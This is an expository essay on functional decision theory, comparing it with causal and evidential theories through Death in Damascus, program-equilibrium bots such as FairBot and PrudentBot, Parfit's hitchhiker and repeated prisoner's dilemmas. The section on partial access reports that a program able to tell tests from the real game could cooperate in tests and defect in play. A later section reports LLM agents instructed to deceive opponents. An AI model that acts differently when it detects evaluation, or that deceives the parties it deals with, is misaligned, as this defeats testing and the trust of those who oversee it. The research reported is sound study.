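A simple program could have produced the same payoffs as Topper's FDT agents by cooperating when the signal indicated its own type and defecting otherwise. It would not have needed to represent any dependence between its choice and its opponent's.

Programs of roughly this kind have won real competitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2004 tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a group from Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 accepted strategies. Their programs opened with a coded sequence of moves to identify one another, and most then sacrificed their own scores to help one of the group win. According to the encyclopedia, a team would benefit even without such sacrifices if its members cooperated with each other and defected against outsiders.

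Agents can cooperate successfully without recognizing each other if they often meet their own kind, for example because they live close together. If a population contains only unconditional cooperators and defectors, and each agent meets her own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random, then with Topper's payoffs cooperators earn more when r is above 1/2. A cooperator gives up 3 in every game, but her chance of receiving 6 is higher than a defector's by r. An FDT agent needs the same probability of facing a copy before she will cooperate in this game. The encyclopedia calls the evolutionary version of the argument uncontroversial because it concerns how well different types do, rather than what either type should choose.

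FDT agents do much worse when they can't recognize one another. Suppose agents receive no signals and meet at random, and 60% are FDT agents while the rest are CDT agents. An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure returns "cooperate", 60% of her opponents will cooperate. Her expected payoff is then 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6, compared with 4 if FDT agents all defect, so she cooperates. The CDT agents then earn 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and they spread until FDT agents no longer have a reason to cooperate. The FDT agents in Topper's simulation win because they can direct most of their cooperation toward one another.

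FDT gives agents a reason to use the signal in this way. A CDT agent who learned that her opponent also followed CDT would still defect, however accurate the signal, so recognition alone would gain her nothing. EDT also gives agents such a reason. With a 90% accurate signal and equal numbers of each type, an EDT agent who saw a signal that her opponent followed EDT would treat her own cooperation as good evidence that he would cooperate, so she would cooperate. If EDT agents replaced the FDT agents in the first generation, they would earn the same 6.8.

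## Players who can predict or read each other

The FDT agents in Topper's simulation received only a noisy signal of an opponent's type. Some players could know much more by predicting an opponent's move or reading the program that will produce it.

### Hiding from a perfect predictor

Levinstein and Soares build much of their case against CDT on a game of hide-and-seek called Death in Damascus, which they adapt from Gibbard and Harper. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Otherwise she survives, which she values at $1,000. Death predicts her perfectly, but he made his prediction yesterday and has to stick to it.

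A CDT agent in this position can't settle on a plan. If she is sure she will stay, she is sure Death will be in Damascus. Her act doesn't affect where he goes, so fleeing looks better. Once she is sure she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better.

The causal decision theorist James Joyce handles such cases with a procedure that draws on Skyrms's model of deliberation. Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. She believes she is rational, so this result makes her more confident that she will flee, and therefore more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. She recalculates with her new probabilities until they stop changing.

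If p is her probability of staying, she stops when the value of staying, $1,000 × (1 − p), equals the value of fleeing, $1,000 × p − $1. This gives p = 0.5005, and each option then seems to her worth $499.50. Joyce says she may now do either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks CDT tells her only what to believe at this point, not what to do. If she can toss a mental coin, she will want one that makes her stay 50.05% of the time.

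Randomizing like this would save her about half the time against an opponent who had to guess. It doesn't help against Death, because Levinstein and Soares stipulate that he also foresees how her mental coin will land. She always dies, and almost half the time she has also paid $1 to go to Aleppo.

An FDT agent treats Death's prediction as dependent on her decision procedure's output. If the procedure returns "flee", Death goes to Aleppo, and she dies there $1 poorer. She therefore stays in Damascus, where she also dies but keeps the dollar. Because FDT can't save her life in this game, its advantage is worth less than a dollar.

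### A coin that Death cannot predict

In a variant by Arif Ahmed, fleeing is free and a man offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she buys it and lets it choose her city, she survives half the time, for an expected payoff of $499. If she doesn't buy it, Death finds her.

A CDT agent declines the coin. Let p now be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − p) and fleeing is worth $1,000 × p, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin is worth $499 whatever p is. When she is nearly sure that she will stay, she prefers the coin to staying, but she prefers fleeing to both.

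The FDT agent buys the coin because she expects $499 with it and certain death without it. An EDT agent also buys it, since buying is good evidence that she will live.

A causal decision theorist can reply much as Lewis did about the twins. Death has already chosen a city, so the other one is safe and costs nothing to enter, whereas the coin costs a dollar and would send the agent to the fatal city half the time. The causal theorist can add that the agent would have bought the coin before Death made his prediction, when buying it could still have affected Death's plans.

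Levinstein and Soares answer that the agent knows she will die if she doesn't buy the coin, so it is "cold comfort" that she would have lived by going elsewhere. This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about twins, because a CDT agent who predicts that she will defect against her twin is still satisfied with defecting, while the agent facing Death would reject either city as soon as she became sure of going there.

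Levinstein and Soares concede that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they add a third game. In it, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she talks to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
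| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities pay more than Olympus wherever Death is, so a CDT agent chooses a city, meets Death there and gets nothing. FDT and EDT agents climb Olympus and get $500. Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, is the only one that Levinstein and Soares think might avoid the CDT agent's outcome.

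In Olympus, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the option that leaves the agent better off is dominated once she holds the other player's move fixed. Someone who already accepts defecting against a twin therefore has little reason to change their mind because of Olympus. The coin is a more troubling case for them, because CDT doesn't recommend either city over the other, yet still rejects the one option that could save the agent.

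### Programs that recognize their own text

Death predicts the agent, but the agent doesn't have to predict Death. When two players try to predict each other, each has to work out what the other will predict, and the reasoning may never end. Theorists have made this problem precise by studying computer programs.

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs.

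The simplest program that cooperates in equilibrium checks whether its opponent's text is identical to its own. If so, it cooperates, and if not, it defects. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call it CliqueBot and trace it to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, as well as to Tennenholtz. (Kleene's theorem makes this kind of self-reference possible.)

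If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets $1,000,000. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1,000. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though it isn't an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma itself.

However, cooperation fails if the programs' texts differ at all. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so the two programs would have defected against each other. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

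A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to accept, but she would have to anticipate each one. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example where this would be hard. Two charitable funds each have an AI system to manage their money, and both funds would benefit if each gave to a shared cause instead of its own local one. The systems may need different code because the funds have different local causes.

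CliqueBot also uses a much stricter test than an FDT agent would, since two programs with different texts can compute the same function.

### FairBot

A better program would predict what its opponent will do. But if two such programs did this by running each other, each run would start another, and neither program would ever finish.

LaVictoire and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs must be in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so these axioms can be used to prove facts about what programs do and what can be proved.

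FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. No opponent can exploit it, provided that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. If FairBot cooperates, there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, so the opponent does cooperate.

What happens when two FairBots meet is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so neither proof seems able to start without the other. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and that all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

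Both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □X means "there is a proof of X in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if □X, then X", then it also proves X.

This is surprising because "if X has a proof, then X is true" seems safe to assert about any statement X. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could prove the hypothesis itself.

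Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if □B, then A. Likewise, if □A, then B. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so Peano arithmetic proves them.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there is a proof of A and a proof of B.
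3. By step 1, A and B are then both true. Peano arithmetic has therefore proved "if □(A and B), then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. There is now a proof that each program cooperates. Each FairBot finds the proof about the other, and both cooperate.

The surprising part of step 4 comes from Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Let X stand for "A and B", and let L be a sentence that means "if L has a proof, then X". Suppose that L has a proof. Peano arithmetic then proves "if L has a proof, then X". Since a proof can be checked mechanically, it also proves "L has a proof". It therefore proves X, and by step 3, X is true.

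We have shown that if L has a proof, then X. This is the statement L itself, and the reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, X follows.

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and share no text. In many cases, they cooperate even if they search for proofs from different axioms.

### Which move needs a proof

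The same argument does not work for defection, even though two FairBots could defect against each other without inconsistency. FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if it finds a proof, so a proof that both defect would not trigger their defection.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a variant of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this variant defect against each other when they can search through long enough proofs, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

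The reason is a symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues prove for their version of the axioms. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in two programs also swaps their moves. Two FairBots cooperate, so two copies of FairBot's mirror image, the program with the words swapped, defect. If FairBot plays its mirror image with the same limit on the length of proofs, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. This settles a problem that Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell left open in 2022.

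None of these programs contains any information about payoffs. FairBots do well in the prisoner's dilemma because their programmer correctly chose to make them cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates (CooperateBot), although it could defect and get $1,001,000. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra $1,000. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

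- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against a program that always defects (DefectBot).

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass.

PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for the second test. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it has to show that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would contradict the obvious fact that DefectBot defects, so none exists if Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, a theorem that *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes is a special case of Löb's. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but only for this test. If it used the same axioms for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

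The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| DefectBot | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| FairBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| PrudentBot | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as Gauthier's constrained maximizers do, while PrudentBot defects against them, as an FDT agent would. LaVictoire and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold is in a kind of prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put him in hospital. He could cooperate in return by going out and infecting his friends, but nobody thinks he should.

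*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a longer paper by the same group (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), proves that PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program. The proof covers programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behavior. If such a program considers only how its opponent plays against it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot, because in both cases it can prove only that the opponent cooperates.

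PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs against every opponent in the table, but no program is best against all possible opponents. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with every other. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it would cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not use this to define a precise sense in which PrudentBot is optimal.

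### Limited proof searches

The original FairBot can't run on a real computer, because it may have to search through infinitely many proofs. Critch's version considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Cooperation seems even less likely with this limit, because the two programs' reasoning about each other has to fit within it.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. The proof that both cooperate uses a self-referring sentence like L instead of an endless series of proofs about proofs, and its length grows slowly enough with k to fit within the limit.

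He extended the result to different programs. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and must allow longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits on proof length are high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the mathematics of limited proof searches with Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof.

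A limited search will finish, but it may take far too long because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. LaVictoire and colleagues concede that even the limited versions might need "intractably long computations". However, they wrote a program that uses the logic of provability to calculate efficiently how FairBot, PrudentBot and similar programs would play each other, without searching for the proofs.

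### Simulation with a chance of stopping

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019, called ε-grounded FairBot. As Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it, the program cooperates with probability 1%. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is certain to end, after 100 runs on average. The last program cooperates outright, and each program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

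The small chance of cooperating outright makes the program slightly exploitable. DefectBot would get an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 against it, far less than the $1,000,000 for cooperating. A program that cooperated 99% of the time would also do worse. It would save $10 on average by cooperating less, but lose $9,900 because its opponent would cooperate less too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to submit ε-grounded FairBot.

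*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends the method to games with more players. Each program uses its own random numbers to decide how many further rounds of simulation to run. The resulting equilibria don't depend on the exact text of the programs. If one program always makes the same move in equilibrium, replacing it with any other program that makes that move against the others doesn't change anyone's expected payoff.

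### Partial access to the other program

In practice, a player may be able to test a program without reading it, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which opponent it faces. Their adapted FairBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total is high enough. An opponent that looks like a cooperative program but isn't one can exploit this version, though not the original.

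They prove that mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium outcome if each player can always change what her program does without changing what the opponent observes. For example, suppose the opponent only observes how a program behaves in tests, and the program can tell a test from the real game. A player could then write her program to cooperate in every test and defect in the real game. Mimics can invade populations that use a secret handshake for the same reason.

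Players may have only partial information about each other. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs became more common.

### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand and write programs for such games. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with nearly all the names in the code scrambled.

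They then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The agents could rewrite their programs nine times, after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. Some were told only to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it was useful.

The agents' first programs made the most use of the opponent's code. Later ones mostly ignored it and used variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution among the three kinds of agent, both a population that avoided deception and a deceptive one were stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the agents with no instructions about deception took over.

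These results show that models from 2025 could already predict much of what a program would do from its code. But the games had ten rounds, so a program could reward and punish its opponent without reading the opponent's code, and the agents soon found that this was simpler. The results therefore don't show that reading code produces cooperation in a one-shot game.

### Program games and the case for FDT

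Mutual cooperation in a program game doesn't require anyone to accept FDT. The people who submit the programs can reason causally, as can those who submit policies that respond to similarity. If a programmer's opponent might submit any of the four programs in the payoff table, she has good reason under CDT to submit PrudentBot, because its payoff is never lower than the others' and is sometimes higher. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that program equilibrium "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason".

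FDT could still help programmers choose between equilibria. If both players submit DefectBot, neither can gain by submitting something else. A CDT programmer who is certain her opponent will submit DefectBot has no reason to prefer PrudentBot, since either program would earn her $1,000. Two FDT programmers who know they reason alike would compare the results of both submitting the same program and choose one that cooperates with itself.

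PrudentBot is not an FDT agent either. It follows a fixed rule for one game and never calculates an expected payoff. Nobody can submit FDT itself yet. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full specification would need theories of counterpossibles and of similarity between algorithms, and neither exists yet. Alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired Barasz and colleagues, but they claim to have shown only that a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical.

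We can still work out roughly what an FDT agent would do if she met FairBot. Suppose she is a program, FairBot has her code, and she knows how FairBot works. If her procedure returned "defect", there would be no proof that she cooperates, so FairBot would defect and she would get $1,000. If it returned "cooperate" and FairBot could prove this, FairBot would cooperate and she would get $1,000,000. She therefore cooperates.

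A CDT agent in her place would defect. FairBot already has her code and she can't change its move now, so defecting seems to earn her an extra $1,000. FairBot finds no proof that she cooperates, so it defects too, and both players get $1,000. Critch argues that this reasoning is misplaced, because no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. A causal decision theorist can accept that this never happens and still hold FairBot's move fixed, as she does with a twin's move. But she would rewrite her code to cooperate if she got the chance before FairBot read it. An EDT agent would cooperate with FairBot, since her cooperation would be excellent evidence that FairBot cooperates, so this game doesn't favor FDT over EDT.

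The FDT agent cooperates only if FairBot can prove that she will. If she estimates payoffs from random samples, there may be no such proof even if she is very likely to cooperate. FairBot would then defect whatever she did, so she should defect too. If her reasoning is deterministic and ends, a record of its steps proves what she does, but the record may be longer than FairBot's limit. It would be too long if she ran FairBot's entire search to see how it ends, so she has to reason about FairBot in general terms, as in the argument above.

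Unlike FairBot, which responds to what she will do, CliqueBot responds only to how her program is written. Her program's text differs from CliqueBot's, so CliqueBot would defect against her however she reasoned. She would therefore defect too and get $1,000.

Löb's theorem doesn't establish that two FDT agents who can read each other's code will cooperate the way two FairBots do. FairBot can be written in a few lines because it only has to find out whether its opponent cooperates. An FDT agent also has to work out what would happen if she defected. Once she can prove that she will cooperate, this means reasoning from an assumption she knows to be impossible.

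## Trust and repeated play

In a game of trust, one player acts first and relies on what the other does later. Suppose a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. He can take her to town, which uses some of his time and fuel, or drive on. If he takes her, she can then pay him $1,000 or walk away.

Game theorists usually require the solution of such a game to be subgame perfect, meaning that each player's strategy must be optimal from every point the game could reach, given the other players' strategies, even if play never gets there. A strategy of paying the driver fails this test because, if they reach town, a selfish traveller is $1,000 better off walking away. The driver can work this out, so he leaves her in the desert, although both would have preferred a paid ride.

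### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver can judge a traveller's honesty before deciding whether to take her to town. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, casts the driver as the psychologist Paul Ekman, an expert at reading faces. Ekman asks the traveller whether she can honestly say that she will give him $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach town. If he sees that she is lying, he drives off without her. Both players are selfish, so she won't pay out of gratitude or honesty. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the driver has an ordinary motive, since he wants the money without having to go to court for it.

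The traveller's decision procedure determines both whether she pays in town and whether, back in the desert, she expects to pay. She can't stop her face from showing that expectation. Another Alignment Forum entry, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, says that she predicts her later choice by running a model of her own decision procedure. If the procedure returns "pay", so does the model, and she can truthfully say she will pay. In effect, the traveller in town is playing alongside a twin, her earlier self.

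Yudkowsky and Soares treat being left in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000. Let a be the probability that the driver correctly reads what the traveller would do in town. Her two policies are then worth:

- Pay: a × (−$1,000) + (1 − a) × (−$1,000,000)
- Refuse: a × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − a) × $0

The driver can misjudge the traveller, so one who would pay may be left to die and one who would refuse may get a free ride. Yudkowsky and Soares make the driver 99% accurate, while Topper makes him 70% accurate in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*.

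| Driver's accuracy | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| 70% | −$300,700 | −$700,000 |

The two policies are worth the same when 1,999,000 × a = 1,000,000, so paying is better if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%. In general, for a loss L and a price c, paying is better if the accuracy is above L / (2L − c). The required accuracy rises with the price. If the ride cost $500,000, the driver would have to be right more than two thirds of the time. With a 99% accurate driver, an FDT agent would pay up to about $989,900, so a driver who knows this has a reason to ask for much more than $1,000.

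The same threshold applies to the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems "precisely equivalent". Yet many people think it is rational to pay the driver and also to take both full boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral. If they are right, the feeling that the traveller should pay is weak evidence for FDT, since the problem is supposed to exclude moral motives.

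Topper simulated the transparent boxes with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. The rewards were 10,000 and 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate, so an FDT agent averaged 9,910 and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT agents took over so quickly that starting with only CDT agents made no difference after 200 generations. Unlike in the simulated prisoner's dilemma, FDT agents don't need to meet one another to gain, so even a single FDT mutant does well. Topper also ran six simulations with random rewards and accuracies, and FDT agents quickly took over in three. When the predictor is too inaccurate for the rewards, FDT agents take both boxes too, and neither type has an advantage.

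### Why CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay

A CDT agent in town reasons that nothing she does now can put her back in the desert, so paying would only cost her $1,000. An EDT agent already knows she is in town, so paying would give her no further evidence that she was rescued. Both can foresee this reasoning while talking to the driver, so neither can honestly say she will pay, and he usually leaves them behind.

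EDT agents did as well as FDT agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma and the game against FairBot. They do worse here, even though they recognise the link between the traveller's choice and the driver's. In the desert, an EDT agent would be delighted to learn that she is going to pay. She later refuses because she has updated her probabilities on seeing the town.

An FDT agent doesn't update in this way. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes two lines of reasoning that lead an agent to pay. She can suppose that her procedure for deciding what to do in town had returned "refuse", and conclude that she would have died in the desert. Or she can work out that the best policy includes paying once she sees the town, and follow it when she arrives. An evidential agent who chose her policy before the driver appeared would also pay. The game is therefore stronger support for choosing by policy than for FDT's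 distinction between dependence and correlation.

### The objection from certain loss

Once the traveller is in town, she knows everything relevant to her choice. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her nothing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that such choices don't require any form of expected utility. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs requires an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff to choose the act with the highest payoff. An FDT agent who pays the driver violates this principle.

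MacAskill's own example has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying it expected her to take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her again.

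CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box, which contains the bomb. Even if she values her life at $1 billion, a policy of taking the left box costs her less than a trillionth of a cent on average, because the predictor would almost never put a bomb there. MacAskill considers taking the box with the bomb worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He can answer the objection that nobody should be completely certain of such facts by restating his principle for agents who are nearly certain.

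MacAskill doesn't deny that it is good to be the kind of person who pays the driver. He suggests using CDT to assess people's characters as well as their acts. A trustworthy character has good effects in the desert because the driver can detect it, but the act of paying, which happens later in town, has only a bad effect. On this view, paying is an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition, so he can accept every figure in the table above.

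FDT's defenders reply that the traveller should judge her choice by the value of the policy it belongs to. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, said that FDT is meant to maximize expected utility using the agent's initial probabilities. On those probabilities, a policy of paying a 99% accurate driver has an expected value of −$10,990, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of −$990,000. Both figures stay the same after she arrives in town.

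MacAskill objects that an agent's initial probabilities may be out of date. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus. A commenter answers that even by her old probabilities, the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to like, so following that policy uses what she has learned. Choosing by policy differs from updating only in special cases, such as when someone's prediction of her response affects what she observes.

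The commenter adds that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to explain how agents come to face it. Agents who would take the left box almost never see a bomb in it, so the commenter thinks we should judge them by how they do overall.

Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the predictor can't tell from its choice what the real agent would do on seeing a bomb. The real agent's best policy is then to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb, so FDT recommends the same choice as MacAskill. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too. The hitchhiker problem avoids this ambiguity because the driver asks the traveller what she will do in town.

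The hitchhiker is also an easier case for FDT because the traveller who pays benefits from her policy, since she is alive because the driver foresaw the payment. The agent who takes the bomb gets nothing from her policy, which would have helped her only in cases that didn't occur. But the argument from policies applies equally to both, so someone who accepts it for the traveller needs a further reason to reject it for the bomb. Someone who thinks that only an act's remaining consequences matter can still ask why the traveller, once in town, should care what her policy was worth in the desert.

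### A prisoner's dilemma of ten rounds

If the traveller expected to need more rides, and drivers talked to one another, even a CDT agent would have a reason to pay. Repetition seems to give players a similar reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but this argument has a problem when both players know which round is the last.

Suppose two players meet for ten rounds, each with the familiar payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. Backward induction solves the game from the last round to the first. In round ten, there are no later rounds to influence, so each player defects. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating can't earn them anything later, and they defect. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Both players defect ten times and get 40 each.

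In every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round. Subgame perfection also requires them to plan to defect after any possible moves that weren't made. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) call the result "clearly and dramatically inefficient" and note that people in experiments often cooperate for at least some time.

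Two exact copies who follow FDT can also reason backward from round ten, but they cooperate in that round because each compares 7 for mutual cooperation with 4 for mutual defection. Their choices in round nine can't change that, so each makes the same comparison there and in every earlier round, and they cooperate throughout.

Now suppose the FDT agent plays someone who always follows tit-for-tat. He copies her previous move, so he will defect in the round after she does, but he cannot respond if she defects in round ten, the last. Her best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns her 9 × 7 + 10 = 73. A CDT agent who knew her opponent's strategy would do the same, because her moves cause his later ones.

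| Players | What happens | First player's total | Second player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players who use backward induction and defect in the last round | Both always defect | 40 | 40 |
| Two exact copies who follow FDT | Both always cooperate | 70 | 70 |
| An FDT agent and a tit-for-tat player | She defects only in round ten | 73 | 64 |

The copies need the same input in every round. If one defects by accident, she remembers defecting against a cooperator, while her copy remembers cooperating against a defector. Their procedure's outputs for these two histories are separate variables, as with the two numbered cards, so an FDT agent who chooses single acts now has a reason to defect. Copies who choose whole policies can plan to cooperate after either history.

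Yudkowsky and Soares also apply FDT to an agent who has to cooperate with herself over time. She would gain $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, but she gains $1,000 whenever she skips one. They claim that a CDT agent always skips, because today's visit won't make her future selves go. An FDT agent sees that she will face much the same decision next week, so she expects to keep going if she goes today.

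The example is less damaging to CDT than they suggest. Suppose a CDT agent knows that getting fit takes exactly 36 visits. After 35, she will certainly make the last one, since it brings her $1,000,000. After 34, she can foresee this, so she makes the 35th visit too. By backward induction, she goes from the start. She would skip only if she couldn't predict her later choices or didn't know how many visits she needed.

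### Cooperation from reputation

CDT agents can also cooperate for most of a long repeated prisoner's dilemma if they are slightly unsure about each other. Kreps and colleagues supposed that one player thinks there is a small chance her opponent can only play tit-for-tat.

In the ten-round game, she might reason as follows. If she always defects, she gets 46 against tit-for-tat and 40 against someone who always defects. If she instead cooperates until her opponent defects, and defects in round ten regardless, she gets 73 against tit-for-tat and 37 against the defector. The second plan gains her 27 or loses her 3, so it is better if the chance that her opponent plays tit-for-tat is above 10%.

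An opponent who is free to choose his moves now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If he defects at once, she will defect from then on, and he will get 46. If he cooperates for eight rounds and then defects twice, he will get 70. She can foresee this, which complicates play near the end.

Kreps and colleagues studied sequential equilibria, which extend subgame perfection to players who are unsure about each other. Each action must be part of a strategy that is optimal from that point on, given what the player believes. They proved that in such an equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their proof guarantees that the opponent will imitate tit-for-tat while more than 82 rounds remain. It guarantees nothing for a ten-round game, though they acknowledge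 that their limits are loose.

Cooperation can arise even if the player knows that her opponent isn't a tit-for-tat player, as long as he is unsure whether she knows. He then keeps pretending to be one, and she acts as if she believed him because she benefits too. Players may also cooperate if each suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, but this isn't guaranteed. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a proof that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is almost, but not quite, common knowledge.

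Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model experimentally and found that it predicted play well. The evidence from evolutionary simulations is less favorable to cooperation. Tit-for-tat won a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to limits on which strategies could take part. In Nachbar's own simulations, partial cooperation could last a long time, but defectors eventually exploited it and it died out.

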